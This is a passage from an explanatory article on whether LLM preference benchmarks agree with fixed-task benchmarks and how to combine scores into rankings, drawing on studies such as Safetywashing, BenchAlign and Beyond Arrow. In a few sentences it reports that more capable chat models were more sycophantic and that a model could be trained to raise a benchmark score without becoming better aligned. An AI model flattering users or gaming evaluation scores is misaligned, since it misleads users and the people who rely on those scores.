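Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models of 2024 on four leaderboards and found much weaker agreement. HELM and LiveBench score models against known answers, Chatbot Arena uses volunteers' votes, and Arena-Hard uses a judge model. The intervals below come from the standard formula for a correlation among eight models.

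| Leaderboards compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both fixed tasks) | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (both preferences) | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

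Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference benchmarks do not track established ones. Their figures support this more for the judge model than for human voters, whose preferences correlated with the fixed tasks at 0.65 and 0.68. Schaeffer and colleagues used only human raters, so part of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between people and judge models. The intervals are also so wide that the data can't rule out a strong correlation for any pair.

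### How little four models can show

The study of Llama 2 has even fewer models. Each of its 8,800 correlations (160 benchmarks times 55 ratings) is based on only four data points, so even this many correlations provide limited evidence.

If two measures are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally likely with four models. One unrelated pair in ten will have a correlation stronger than 0.9 in either direction, so each human rating should correlate that strongly with about 16 of the 160 benchmarks by chance. Chance alone would probably have produced the result that Schaeffer and colleagues call promising, which is that every human rating correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks. For the same reason, it means little that the benchmarks that best matched the ratings included questions on nutrition and a word-sorting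 task.

The researchers also looked for underlying dimensions in their table of correlations using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. They found only three patterns with any strength and interpreted them as a general ability plus subtler factors, including one for safety. But four models can't produce more than three patterns, and random numbers in place of the scores would also have given three. A correlation depends only on how far each score lies above or below the average, and for each benchmark or rating these four differences add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

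The positive correlations are too common to be due to chance, but model size can explain them. The four models came from one family and differed mainly in size. Larger versions did better on most benchmarks and pleased raters more, and any two measures that rise with size will correlate. The negative correlations for safety might mean, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, that more capable models break rules more easily. They could also be due to chance, since there were only four models, and a correlation doesn't show how much the ratings fell.

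Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings by fitting a linear model to three of the four chat models, with about 150 benchmark scores as predictors, and testing it on the fourth. Most predictions were close. With so many predictors, many different sets of weights fit three models perfectly, so a perfect fit does not guarantee accuracy on the fourth. But when the 13B or 34B model is left out, the prediction only has to fall between the ratings of the smaller and larger models, and a line fitted to model size alone might predict it as well. The researchers warn against over-interpreting the result. Predicting the ratings of a model from a different family would have been a harder test.

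### Range of ability and differences in training

Two measures correlate more weakly among similar models than among very different ones, even if the relation between them is the same. Suppose benchmark scores and win rates correlate at *r* across a wide range of models. If the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction *k* of its former size while the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation becomes

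r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

A correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.46 when the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size. Testing only top models could therefore produce results like those of Feuer and colleagues, even if benchmarks predict preferences well across models in general.

Liu and colleagues published scores for 23 models, which they ordered by Chatbot Arena votes after a statistical correction for style. The table shows rank correlations with that order, computed from their scores. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions, which a program can check. MixEval consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions matched to real users' queries.

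| Benchmark | All 23 models | The eight highest in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (judge model) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| IFEval (fixed rules) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MixEval (known answers) | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Across all 23 models, IFEval, the rule-based test, predicted votes as well as the judge model did. Among the top eight, both fixed-task benchmarks did much worse, while the judge model's scores still tracked the votes closely. This is roughly what Feuer and colleagues found. But Llama 3.3 70B accounts for most of IFEval's drop. It had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models but only tied for sixth place in the votes. Without it, the correlation between IFEval scores and votes among the other seven is 0.89.

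The narrow range of model ability explains only part of the weaker correlation with human votes. Among the same eight models, LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other but at 0.65 and 0.68 with human votes, so the models still differed enough for two tests of similar skills to agree. Leading models from different companies also differ in their alignment training, which can change how much people like an answer without changing how many problems the model solves. These differences were much smaller among the Llama 2 models, which all had the same sort of training.

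Strong correlations also tend to weaken over time. Liu and colleagues found that every preference benchmark they tested correlated less with Chatbot Arena than its developers had reported at release, probably because the newer models were stronger and harder to tell apart.

### "Safetywashing" and the capability score

If people mostly prefer more capable models, a higher preference score may reflect only greater capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about many measures of safety and alignment. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

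To test a measure, they first reduced each model's general ability to one number, its capability score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 fixed-task benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then standardised each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. The capability score is a weighted sum:

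capability score = w₁ × (standardised score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (standardised score on benchmark 12)

Principal component analysis sets the weights to spread the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The resulting weighted sum, called the first component, best captures what the benchmarks have in common. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. If the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The strongest model listed, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56.

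Ren and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety measure, with every measure scored so that higher meant safer. They also computed each safety measure's correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

| Measure | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (judge model) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
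| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |

For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They conclude that preference benchmarks "largely measure upstream model capabilities and compute investment". They advise developers to publish such correlations for any new safety benchmark, and to claim better safety only when it has improved more than capability gains alone would explain.

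The conclusion is well supported for MT-Bench but too strong for Chatbot Arena. A correlation of 62.1% between two rankings means that one accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the other. The 67.5% figure is also too low a standard, because it compares single benchmarks with one another, while Ren and colleagues compared the safety measures with a composite of 12 benchmarks. When one component accounts for 70.8% of the variation in a set of benchmarks, the typical benchmark in the set correlates with that component at about √0.708, or 84%. MT-Bench comes close to 84%, but Chatbot Arena falls well short.

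A shared cause could also produce the correlation. A company that can afford more computing power can also afford more raters and better alignment training. Its models would then be both more capable and better aligned, so even a benchmark that measured alignment perfectly would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues' correlations are consistent with both this explanation and a benchmark that measures only capability. They do show that a developer can't support a claim of better alignment with a higher MT-Bench score alone, since a larger model would probably have scored higher too.

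The method is most useful for separating measures that sound alike. Some items in the bias test BBQ are ambiguous, and others supply the missing information. Scores on the ambiguous items correlated with capability at −37.3%, and scores on the others at 76.8%. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy resembles a reasoning score, but given this difference, their result probably depends on how many items of each type the accuracy includes.

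The negative result for sycophancy matters particularly for preference scores because the more capable of these models, which are mostly from 2023 and 2024, were more sycophantic and also did better in preference tests. Anthropic later reported that sycophancy fell from one Claude model to the next, so greater capability does not inevitably bring more sycophancy.

### From differences between models to the effect of training

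A correlation across models, strong or weak, does not show how a single model's preference and task scores change when a developer trains it. In this invented example, three models of different sizes go through the same alignment training.

| Model | Benchmark before | Win rate before | Benchmark after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Medium | 55% | 40% | 53% | 55% |
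| Large | 70% | 50% | 68% | 65% |

The correlation between benchmark score and win rate across the three models is exactly 1 before and after training, yet training raised every win rate by 15 points and lowered every benchmark score by 2. Across the models, a win rate 10 points higher goes with a benchmark score 15 points higher, so someone who used that pattern to predict the effect of training would have expected scores to rise by 22.5 points.

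If a leaderboard listed all six versions, the correlation would be 0.68. Real leaderboards also mix models that differ in size and alignment training, so a moderate correlation there could come from two strong effects in opposite directions.

The three LLaMA-3-8B models that Feuer and colleagues trained with DPO also received higher scores from the judge model but lost some world knowledge. This is consistent with the positive correlations on leaderboards, where models differ in size and pretraining, because both stayed fixed during DPO.

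The same measure can even be informative for one of these purposes and misleading for the other. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what turns out to be true, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right a share *p* of the time. Its Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

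The first term of the Brier score measures the error in a model's confidence, and the second depends only on its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives 100% confidence scores 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Reducing its confidence to 90% without changing its answers improves its score to 0.09, and all of that improvement comes from better calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of the confidence error alone correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%.

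A defender of preference benchmarks could therefore accept Ren and colleagues' correlations and propose that developers use these scores only to compare versions of the same model. Ren and colleagues think this kind of rule is too weak, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score by any available means, including a larger model. That is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies' models, but it does not apply to an experiment in which the researcher keeps the starting model fixed.

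### Separating model size from specific abilities

A single capability score also combines things that a developer may want to measure separately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, found that the first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the variation in scores. Parameter count typically predicted about half of the variation in that component, so apparent differences in general ability may partly reflect model size.

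The thesis proposes a latent-factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved abilities produce the task scores. Unlike earlier models of this type, it includes size explicitly:

ability = effect of size × log(number of parameters) + other differences between models

task score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

The equations describe the scores after a transformation that accounts for lucky guesses and slower gains near the top of the scale. A conventional factor model of the untransformed scores had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. The new model had three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, understanding meaning (including sarcasm), and tracking changes over several steps.

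The thesis takes this as a sign that the single general ability appeared only because size was left out. But the transformation probably broke up the dominant factor, because the thesis's version with the transformation but without size also had three large factors, with almost the same shares. Including size did improve the balance between fit and complexity, and all three abilities still correlated with size. After controlling for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that do well on one task tend to do well on others for reasons besides size.

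The new model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47). The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis analysed no preference data, but its approach could refine Ren and colleagues' test. Researchers could correlate win rates with several abilities and with model size to see whether voters favour larger models in general or respond to something more specific, such as better understanding of sarcasm.

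### Benchmarks designed to predict preferences

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the link between benchmarks and preferences. In Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, the method, called BenchAlign, keeps the questions of existing benchmarks but changes how much each one counts. An ordinary accuracy gives every question the same weight. BenchAlign gives each question its own weight and adjusts the weights until the total scores put pairs of models in the preferred order. When model *i* should rank above model *j*, the penalty for their scores *s* is

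log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The penalty is small if model *i* is well ahead and grows steadily as it falls further behind. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each model's strength computed from its answers to benchmark questions.

The researchers used results for more than 4,300 models on about 21,000 questions. No human votes exist for that many models, so they simulated preferences with reward models, which scored each model's answers to the prompts in IFEval. They learned the weights from models below a certain size and tested them on larger ones. The table shows rank correlations for models with at least 30 billion parameters. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA are the reward models.

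| Ranking method | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Honesty (DPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, unweighted | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Best single task | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| BenchAlign | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

With ArmoRM's helpfulness scores as the target, BenchAlign put 76.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60.5% for the unweighted benchmarks. Impressively, weights learned from small models carried over to large ones. But the helpfulness results differ greatly between the two reward models, although both are supposed to measure the same quality, so the result depends heavily on whose preferences the benchmark is meant to predict.

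The method also needs a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when they didn't know in advance which ones were informative. As few as 20 models could be enough, but they could identify the right 20 only by trying many groups. They also found that benchmarks must already have some positive correlation with the preferences, so reweighting can't make an irrelevant benchmark useful. And they acknowledge that anyone with a reliable preference ranking to learn from may not need the new benchmark.

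Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AlignEval, ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers, not by the quality of their own. Each of its 2,671 items contains a prompt and two answers, and the model under test must pick the better one. Its score depends on how often its choices match those of a strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The idea came from an experiment with 15 models. GPT-4o assessed how well each model wrote and judged answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, and the two resulting rankings correlated at 0.97. The correlation was lower (0.79) when the researchers included pairs on which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers. It was also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o as the standard.

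Across 23 models, AlignEval's ranking had a correlation with Chatbot Arena's of 0.86 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 using Claude's. Averaging its ranks with those from IFEval raised both figures to 0.95. IFEval alone, under its more lenient scoring, reached 0.92 (95% interval about 0.82 to 0.97), so AlignEval's test of judging added little to IFEval's simple test of following instructions. AlignEval's main advantage is that a developer can test a new model without paying for a judge, but it does not remove the judge's biases. The version with Claude's labels ranked an earlier Claude model first, and the version with GPT-4o's labels ranked an earlier GPT-4o second.

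### Does predicting preferences make a benchmark better?

Choosing the benchmark that predicts preferences most accurately can mean choosing a worse measure of alignment if the preferences also depend on something else, such as style. Suppose that raters' choices depend equally on an answer's quality and its style, and that the two are uncorrelated across models. A benchmark that measured quality perfectly would correlate with the raters' choices at only 0.71. A benchmark that combined quality and style as the raters do would correlate with their choices at 1, but with quality at only 0.71.

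BenchAlign could produce a benchmark like that without anyone noticing. It gives more weight to questions that separate preferred models from others, whatever the reason. If models that write in an attractive style also happen to do well on certain logic puzzles, those puzzles will count for more. The method as described also does not rule out negative weights, so a model could improve its score by answering some questions wrongly. The link to alignment can become very indirect. For example, the "honesty" target is a reward model's prediction, learned from GPT-4's ratings, of how honest a model's answers are. The prompts being answered mainly test whether the model can follow precise instructions.

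AlignEval has a different weakness, because it tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, and a model that can do so may still not give one. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their ethics tests, where more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that a developer could train a model to be a better judge and raise its AlignEval score without improving its alignment much. Adding IFEval makes this harder but does not prevent it, since a model can follow instructions precisely and still flatter its users.

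Predicting preferences is easier to justify when the claim is only about helpfulness. If informed users prefer one model's help and a benchmark ranks the models the other way round, the benchmark may be testing skills that those users don't need. Predictions are also useful during development, when a team has to choose among dozens of versions and can't collect votes on all of them. The team should still check the chosen version with human raters, because the weights describe differences between existing models and further training may change the pattern.

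Predicting human preferences is a poor goal for a benchmark of honesty or safety. Developers use fixed-task benchmarks alongside preference judgements partly to catch faults that raters miss, and a benchmark adjusted to agree with raters will tend to miss the same faults. To show that a reweighted benchmark measures alignment better, its designers would need to test it against behaviour that raters can't easily see, such as whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects.

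## Combining preference and task results into one score

Tests of a new model usually give mixed results, such as a higher win rate but a slightly lower benchmark score. An aggregation rule combines these results into one score or ranking, and the choice of rule can determine which model ranks first. Feuer and colleagues published a set of scores small enough to work through by hand, for LLaMA-3-8B fine-tuned on three datasets with and without DPO.

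| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

### The arithmetic mean

The most common rule adds up a model's scores s₁ to sₘ on m measures and divides by m:

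mean = (s₁ + … + sₘ) ÷ m

Taking an unweighted average of preference and task results assumes that a point on one measure is worth as much as a point on any other, and that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

Tulu + DPO beats Magpie + DPO on all three fixed-task measures, with a mean of 40.0 against 36.4. Adding the judge-model score to the average puts Magpie + DPO ahead, 37.5 to 33.1, because its 28.4-point lead on that score outweighs its three deficits, which total 10.8 points. Adding the judge-model score can also change whether DPO appears to help. For the UltraChat model, DPO lowers the three-measure mean by 1.1 points but raises the four-measure mean by 0.35.

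The judge-model score has so much influence because it varies most. It ranges over 36.5 points across the six models, while no other measure ranges over more than 8. A measure on which all the models scored the same would not affect their order, however important it was. So equal weights in the formula don't give the measures equal influence on the result.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to choose them. If the judge-model score has weight *w* and the other three measures share the rest equally, Magpie + DPO scores higher than Tulu + DPO whenever *w* is above about 11%. DPO improves the UltraChat model's total only when *w* is above about 19%. At 15%, a developer would rank the Magpie model first but conclude that DPO had made the UltraChat model worse. Grouping the measures also sets weights. If the three fixed-task measures together make up half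 the total and the judge-model score makes up the other half, Magpie + DPO leads by more than 12 points.

Sampling error explains only some of these reversals. Feuer and colleagues give 95% margins of about 0.5 points for world knowledge, 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. They give no margins for these judge-model scores, but mention that margins on that benchmark can reach 4 points. If the errors are independent and the judge's margin is 4 points, Tulu + DPO leads on the three-measure mean by 1.9 to 5.3 points, and Magpie + DPO on the four-measure mean by 2.5 to 6.3. Both leads are larger than chance would explain, so more test items would not settle which model is better. For the UltraChat model, both intervals include zero, so the data don't show whether DPO raised or lowered either mean.

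Even a change of units can reverse the order. The judge-model score is a win rate against a fixed baseline, an early GPT-4, and Feuer and colleagues found that the choice of baseline was one of the two factors that affected the scores most. If the baseline had been 300 Elo points stronger, and assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds, Tulu + DPO would have won about 2.5% of comparisons and Magpie + DPO about 10.9%. The gap between them would have shrunk from 28 points to 8, and Tulu + DPO would have had the higher four-measure mean, 30.6 to 30.0, with no change in either model's answers or in the judge's opinion of which were better.

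### Standardising the scores first

One remedy is to standardise the scores, as Ren and colleagues did for their capability score, before taking a plain mean. If μₜ is the average score on measure *t* and σₜ is the standard deviation across the models, then

standardised mean = [(s₁ − μ₁) ÷ σ₁ + … + (sₘ − μₘ) ÷ σₘ] ÷ m

Every measure now has the same spread, and Tulu + DPO again ranks first, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.11 for Magpie + DPO. DPO lowers the UltraChat model's score by 0.33.

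Standardising assumes that one standard deviation matters equally on every measure. In this example, the standard deviation is 1.4 points for world knowledge and 11.7 for the judge-model score, so one point of knowledge counts as much as about eight points on the judge-model score. This ratio depends on which six models are in the table, not on a decision about how much knowledge should count. Without Magpie + DPO, whose judge-model score is far above the rest, the judge-model score would count for more, and the UltraChat model's loss from DPO would be 0.19.

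Standardising can also magnify noise. If models hardly differ in a skill, much of the spread in their scores is chance, but standardising stretches it to the same size as a real difference in another skill. The instruction-following scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 points across models, and each score has a standard error of about 1.8, so some of that spread may well be luck. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) also object, in *What are the best systems?*, that putting scores on a common scale does not account for how difficult each task is.

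### Mean win rate and Borda count

Rank-based rules avoid the question of units by ignoring the size of the differences. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each measure, averaged over the measures. With n models,

mean win rate = [(models beaten on measure 1) + … + (models beaten on measure m)] ÷ [m × (n − 1)]

This win rate is how often one score beats another on a measure that may be a mathematics test, whereas the win rate from preference judgements is how often one answer is preferred to another.

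The Borda count gives a model n − 1 points for first place on a measure, n − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last, then adds up the points across measures. If no models tie on any measure, this total is the numerator of the formula above, so the two rules produce the same ranking.

| Model | Mean of three fixed-task measures | Mean of all four | Standardised mean of all four | Borda points | Mean win rate |
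|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 40.0 | 31.1 | 0.62 | 13 | 65% |
| Tulu + DPO | 40.0 | 33.1 | 0.73 | 16 | 80% |
| Magpie | 34.7 | 30.5 | −0.77 | 7 | 35% |
| Magpie + DPO | 36.4 | 37.5 | 0.11 | 10 | 50% |
| UltraChat | 37.5 | 30.4 | −0.18 | 7 | 35% |
| UltraChat + DPO | 36.4 | 30.8 | −0.51 | 7 | 35% |

Rank-based rules give every step in a ranking equal weight. On safety, Magpie + DPO gains one point for beating UltraChat + DPO by 0.4, which is within the margin of error. It also gains one point for beating the next-best model by 22.8 in the judge's evaluation. Small random differences can therefore move a model up or down as much as large real ones.

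These rules do have an advantage: the result stays the same under any change of units that keeps the order, including the stronger baseline in the example above. Colombo and colleagues, who recommend a Borda count, also tested it with simulated data. They gave 20 systems a known order, then replaced the scores on some of 20 tasks with scores that reversed it. The mean produced a badly wrong ranking once two to five tasks were corrupted, depending on how much the systems differed. A Borda count taken first within each task and then across tasks withstood corruption of about half the tasks. They use Borda as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. The exact consensus is very slow to compute when there are many models.

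The weakness of rank-based rules is that the order of two models can depend on a third. The UltraChat models with and without DPO tie at 7 Borda points each. Removing Magpie + DPO from the table would put the version with DPO ahead by 6 points to 5, while removing Tulu + DPO instead would put the version without DPO ahead by 7 to 6. A developer checking whether DPO had helped the UltraChat model would get opposite answers depending on which unrelated model was left out.

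### Minimum standards and refusing to combine

With all the rules so far, a high score on one measure can compensate for a low score on another. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, list this among the questionable assumptions behind averages. Few people would accept that a model's pleasant manner makes up for its help with dangerous requests. A developer who rejects such trades can set a minimum standard cₜ for each measure and accept a model only if

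sₜ ≥ cₜ on every measure t

Suppose the minimums are 22 for world knowledge, 38 for instruction following, 48 for safety and 10 for the judge-model score. Only Tulu + DPO passes. If the developer lowers the knowledge minimum to 21.5, Magpie + DPO passes too. If the developer also raises the judge-model minimum to 15, Tulu + DPO fails and only Magpie + DPO passes. Anyone who sets the minimums after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. Sampling error matters most when a score is close to a minimum. Magpie + DPO scores 21.8 on knowledge and fails the original minimum of 22, but its 95% interval of 21.3 to 22.3 includes that minimum.

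A minimum standard does not rank the models that pass, and it treats a near miss like a complete failure. The comparisons by Rofin and colleagues include a softer version that adds up how far a system falls short of a minimum and ignores anything above it.

The strictest option is not to combine the measures. One model then counts as better than another only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. This needs no weights or common units, but it often leaves two models unranked. On the three fixed-task measures, one model dominates the other in 8 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. When the judge-model score is included, only one such pair remains, in which Tulu + DPO dominates the UltraChat model without DPO. None of the three DPO models dominates, or is dominated by, its own version before DPO.

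Unless two models are tied on every existing measure, adding a measure can break dominance between them but can't create it. If two models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, one would dominate the other in one case out of eight with four independent measures, and in about one out of 500 with ten. For a large suite, "no worse" therefore has to mean "no worse by more than a stated margin", which an equivalence or non-inferiority test can check.

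Feuer and colleagues define better alignment using a demanding form of this rule, which requires a statistically significant improvement on all three of their fixed-task measures. They acknowledge that their definition assumes a single better-aligned model exists, and they call this assumption controversial. Most benchmark designers still want a complete ranking, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) observes about comparisons of optimisation algorithms. A partial ranking is less convenient, but where it leaves two models unranked, the reader can see that the choice depends on what the model is for.

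### Arrow's theorem

The faults of the rank-based rules are not accidents of design. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a suite ordinal if it combines only the tasks' rankings, and cardinal if it combines the scores themselves. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, applies to ordinal suites. With at least two measures and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

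- It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns one consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every measure puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders A and B. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single measure decides the order of every pair regardless of the others.

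Mean win rate breaks the independence condition, as the two UltraChat models showed. A majority vote of the measures on each pair of models meets that condition but can produce an inconsistent ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on MMLU's formal logic questions, using accuracy, speed and brevity as the measures. GPT-4 was more accurate and briefer than Qwen1.5, so it won by two measures to one. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, which was faster and briefer than GPT-4. Each model beat one of the others and lost to the other, so no ranking can agree with all three votes. Gordienko and colleagues searched groups of three models and three measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

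They also looked for cases where adding a model changed the order of the others under a rule equivalent to Borda. On world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than every other model on the list. They found such changes in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The arithmetic mean avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of the differences as well as the rankings. Adding a new model never changes the order of two existing ones. However, somebody has to make the scores comparable. Otherwise, the mean can come close to breaking the last condition. In the four-measure mean, a 28-point gap on the judge measure was enough to outweigh the other three measures combined.

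### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt define a suite's diversity as how differently its tasks rank the models. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, they found that more diverse suites were also more sensitive to changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding a weak model to an ordinal suite.

If every task ranks the models in the same order, any sensible rule returns that order, whatever the weights and whichever other models are included, but the extra tasks add little information. When the tasks disagree, the overall ranking depends on how the rule combines them, and small changes can alter it. Developers build mixed suites because preference judgements and fixed tasks measure different things, so the suites that benefit most from a second kind of evidence also have the least stable overall rankings.

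Rofin and colleagues observed both effects when they used several voting rules to re-rank the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks. On GLUE, every rule ranked the same system first as the mean did. On SuperGLUE, three rules produced a different winner, including plurality, which counts only first places, and the Dowdall rule, which favours top places by giving one point for first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The human baseline, which the GLUE leaderboard lists alongside the models, rose by as many as 13 places under some rules.

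They then built up each leaderboard one system at a time in random order and counted how often adding a system changed the order of those already ranked. This never happened with the mean. On GLUE, which has 30 entries, it happened on average about eight times with Borda, nine with Dowdall, and three with Copeland, which ranks each system by its majority victories minus its defeats. However, Copeland left more systems tied, so there were fewer orderings to reverse.

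### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real measures don't produce them all. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns under which a majority vote between each pair of models gives a consistent ranking and meets the theorem's other conditions.

Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Model size might be such a line, if the smallest models score best on speed and larger ones score best on accuracy. Rankings are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other, though the higher group may differ between measures. Both patterns guarantee a consistent ranking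 when the number of measures is odd. In the third pattern, any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The three fixed-task measures in the worked example are group-separable. All of them put both Tulu models above the other four. Among those four, the Magpie model without DPO is always either first or last, and among the remaining three, so is the UltraChat model without DPO. A majority vote therefore gives a consistent order:

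Tulu + DPO, Tulu, UltraChat, Magpie + DPO, UltraChat + DPO, Magpie

The judge-model score breaks this pattern because it ranks the two Tulu models fourth and last. Across the four measures, Magpie + DPO ties with UltraChat, and UltraChat ties with UltraChat + DPO, but Magpie + DPO beats UltraChat + DPO on three of the four. Tulu + DPO still beats every other model.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often the patterns occur in HELM's results for MMLU, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures. In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one pattern held for all 57 subjects. The result depended heavily on which measures they combined. The table gives the percentage of cases with each property. Each case is one subject with one set of models and three measures.

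| Measures combined | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The top row is less encouraging than it looks because its accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match a model's output to the answer key. They are nearly the same measure, so there is little to combine. A mixed suite is more like the bottom row. Most of the sets also contained very few models. The 60 sets that the researchers chose at random had three to five each. The patterns became rarer as the sets grew, and public leaderboards often compare dozens of models.

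The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking, so the researchers recommend further checks when none of them holds. The designer first checks whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway and, if not, whether one model still beats all the others. If no model does, the designer can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a different collection, only 4 of 80 datasets showed one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a clear winner, and all but one of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist smaller than the full set. This is often enough for a developer who only has to choose one model. The four-measure example has a winner under this procedure, Tulu + DPO, but no full ranking.

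### Changing a ranking by training for single benchmarks

A developer may also try to raise a model's rank by training it on some of a suite's tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks this would take under different rules for combining scores. Under the arithmetic mean, a model that trails the leader by an average of d points over m tasks needs m × d more points in total to catch up. The developer picks the tasks with the most room for improvement until the possible gains add up to that amount.

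In the worked example, UltraChat + DPO trails the leader by 6.7 points on the four-measure mean, so it needs about 27 more points in total across the four measures. The developer could gain all of them by raising the model's score from the judge model from 13.8 to 41. UltraChat + DPO would then rank first on the mean with no improvement in knowledge, instruction following or safety. Its mean win rate would rise only from 35% to 45%, far below Tulu + DPO's 80%.

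The researchers repeated the calculation for real suites, taking each model in turn as the one to promote. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
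| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority vote on each pair | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

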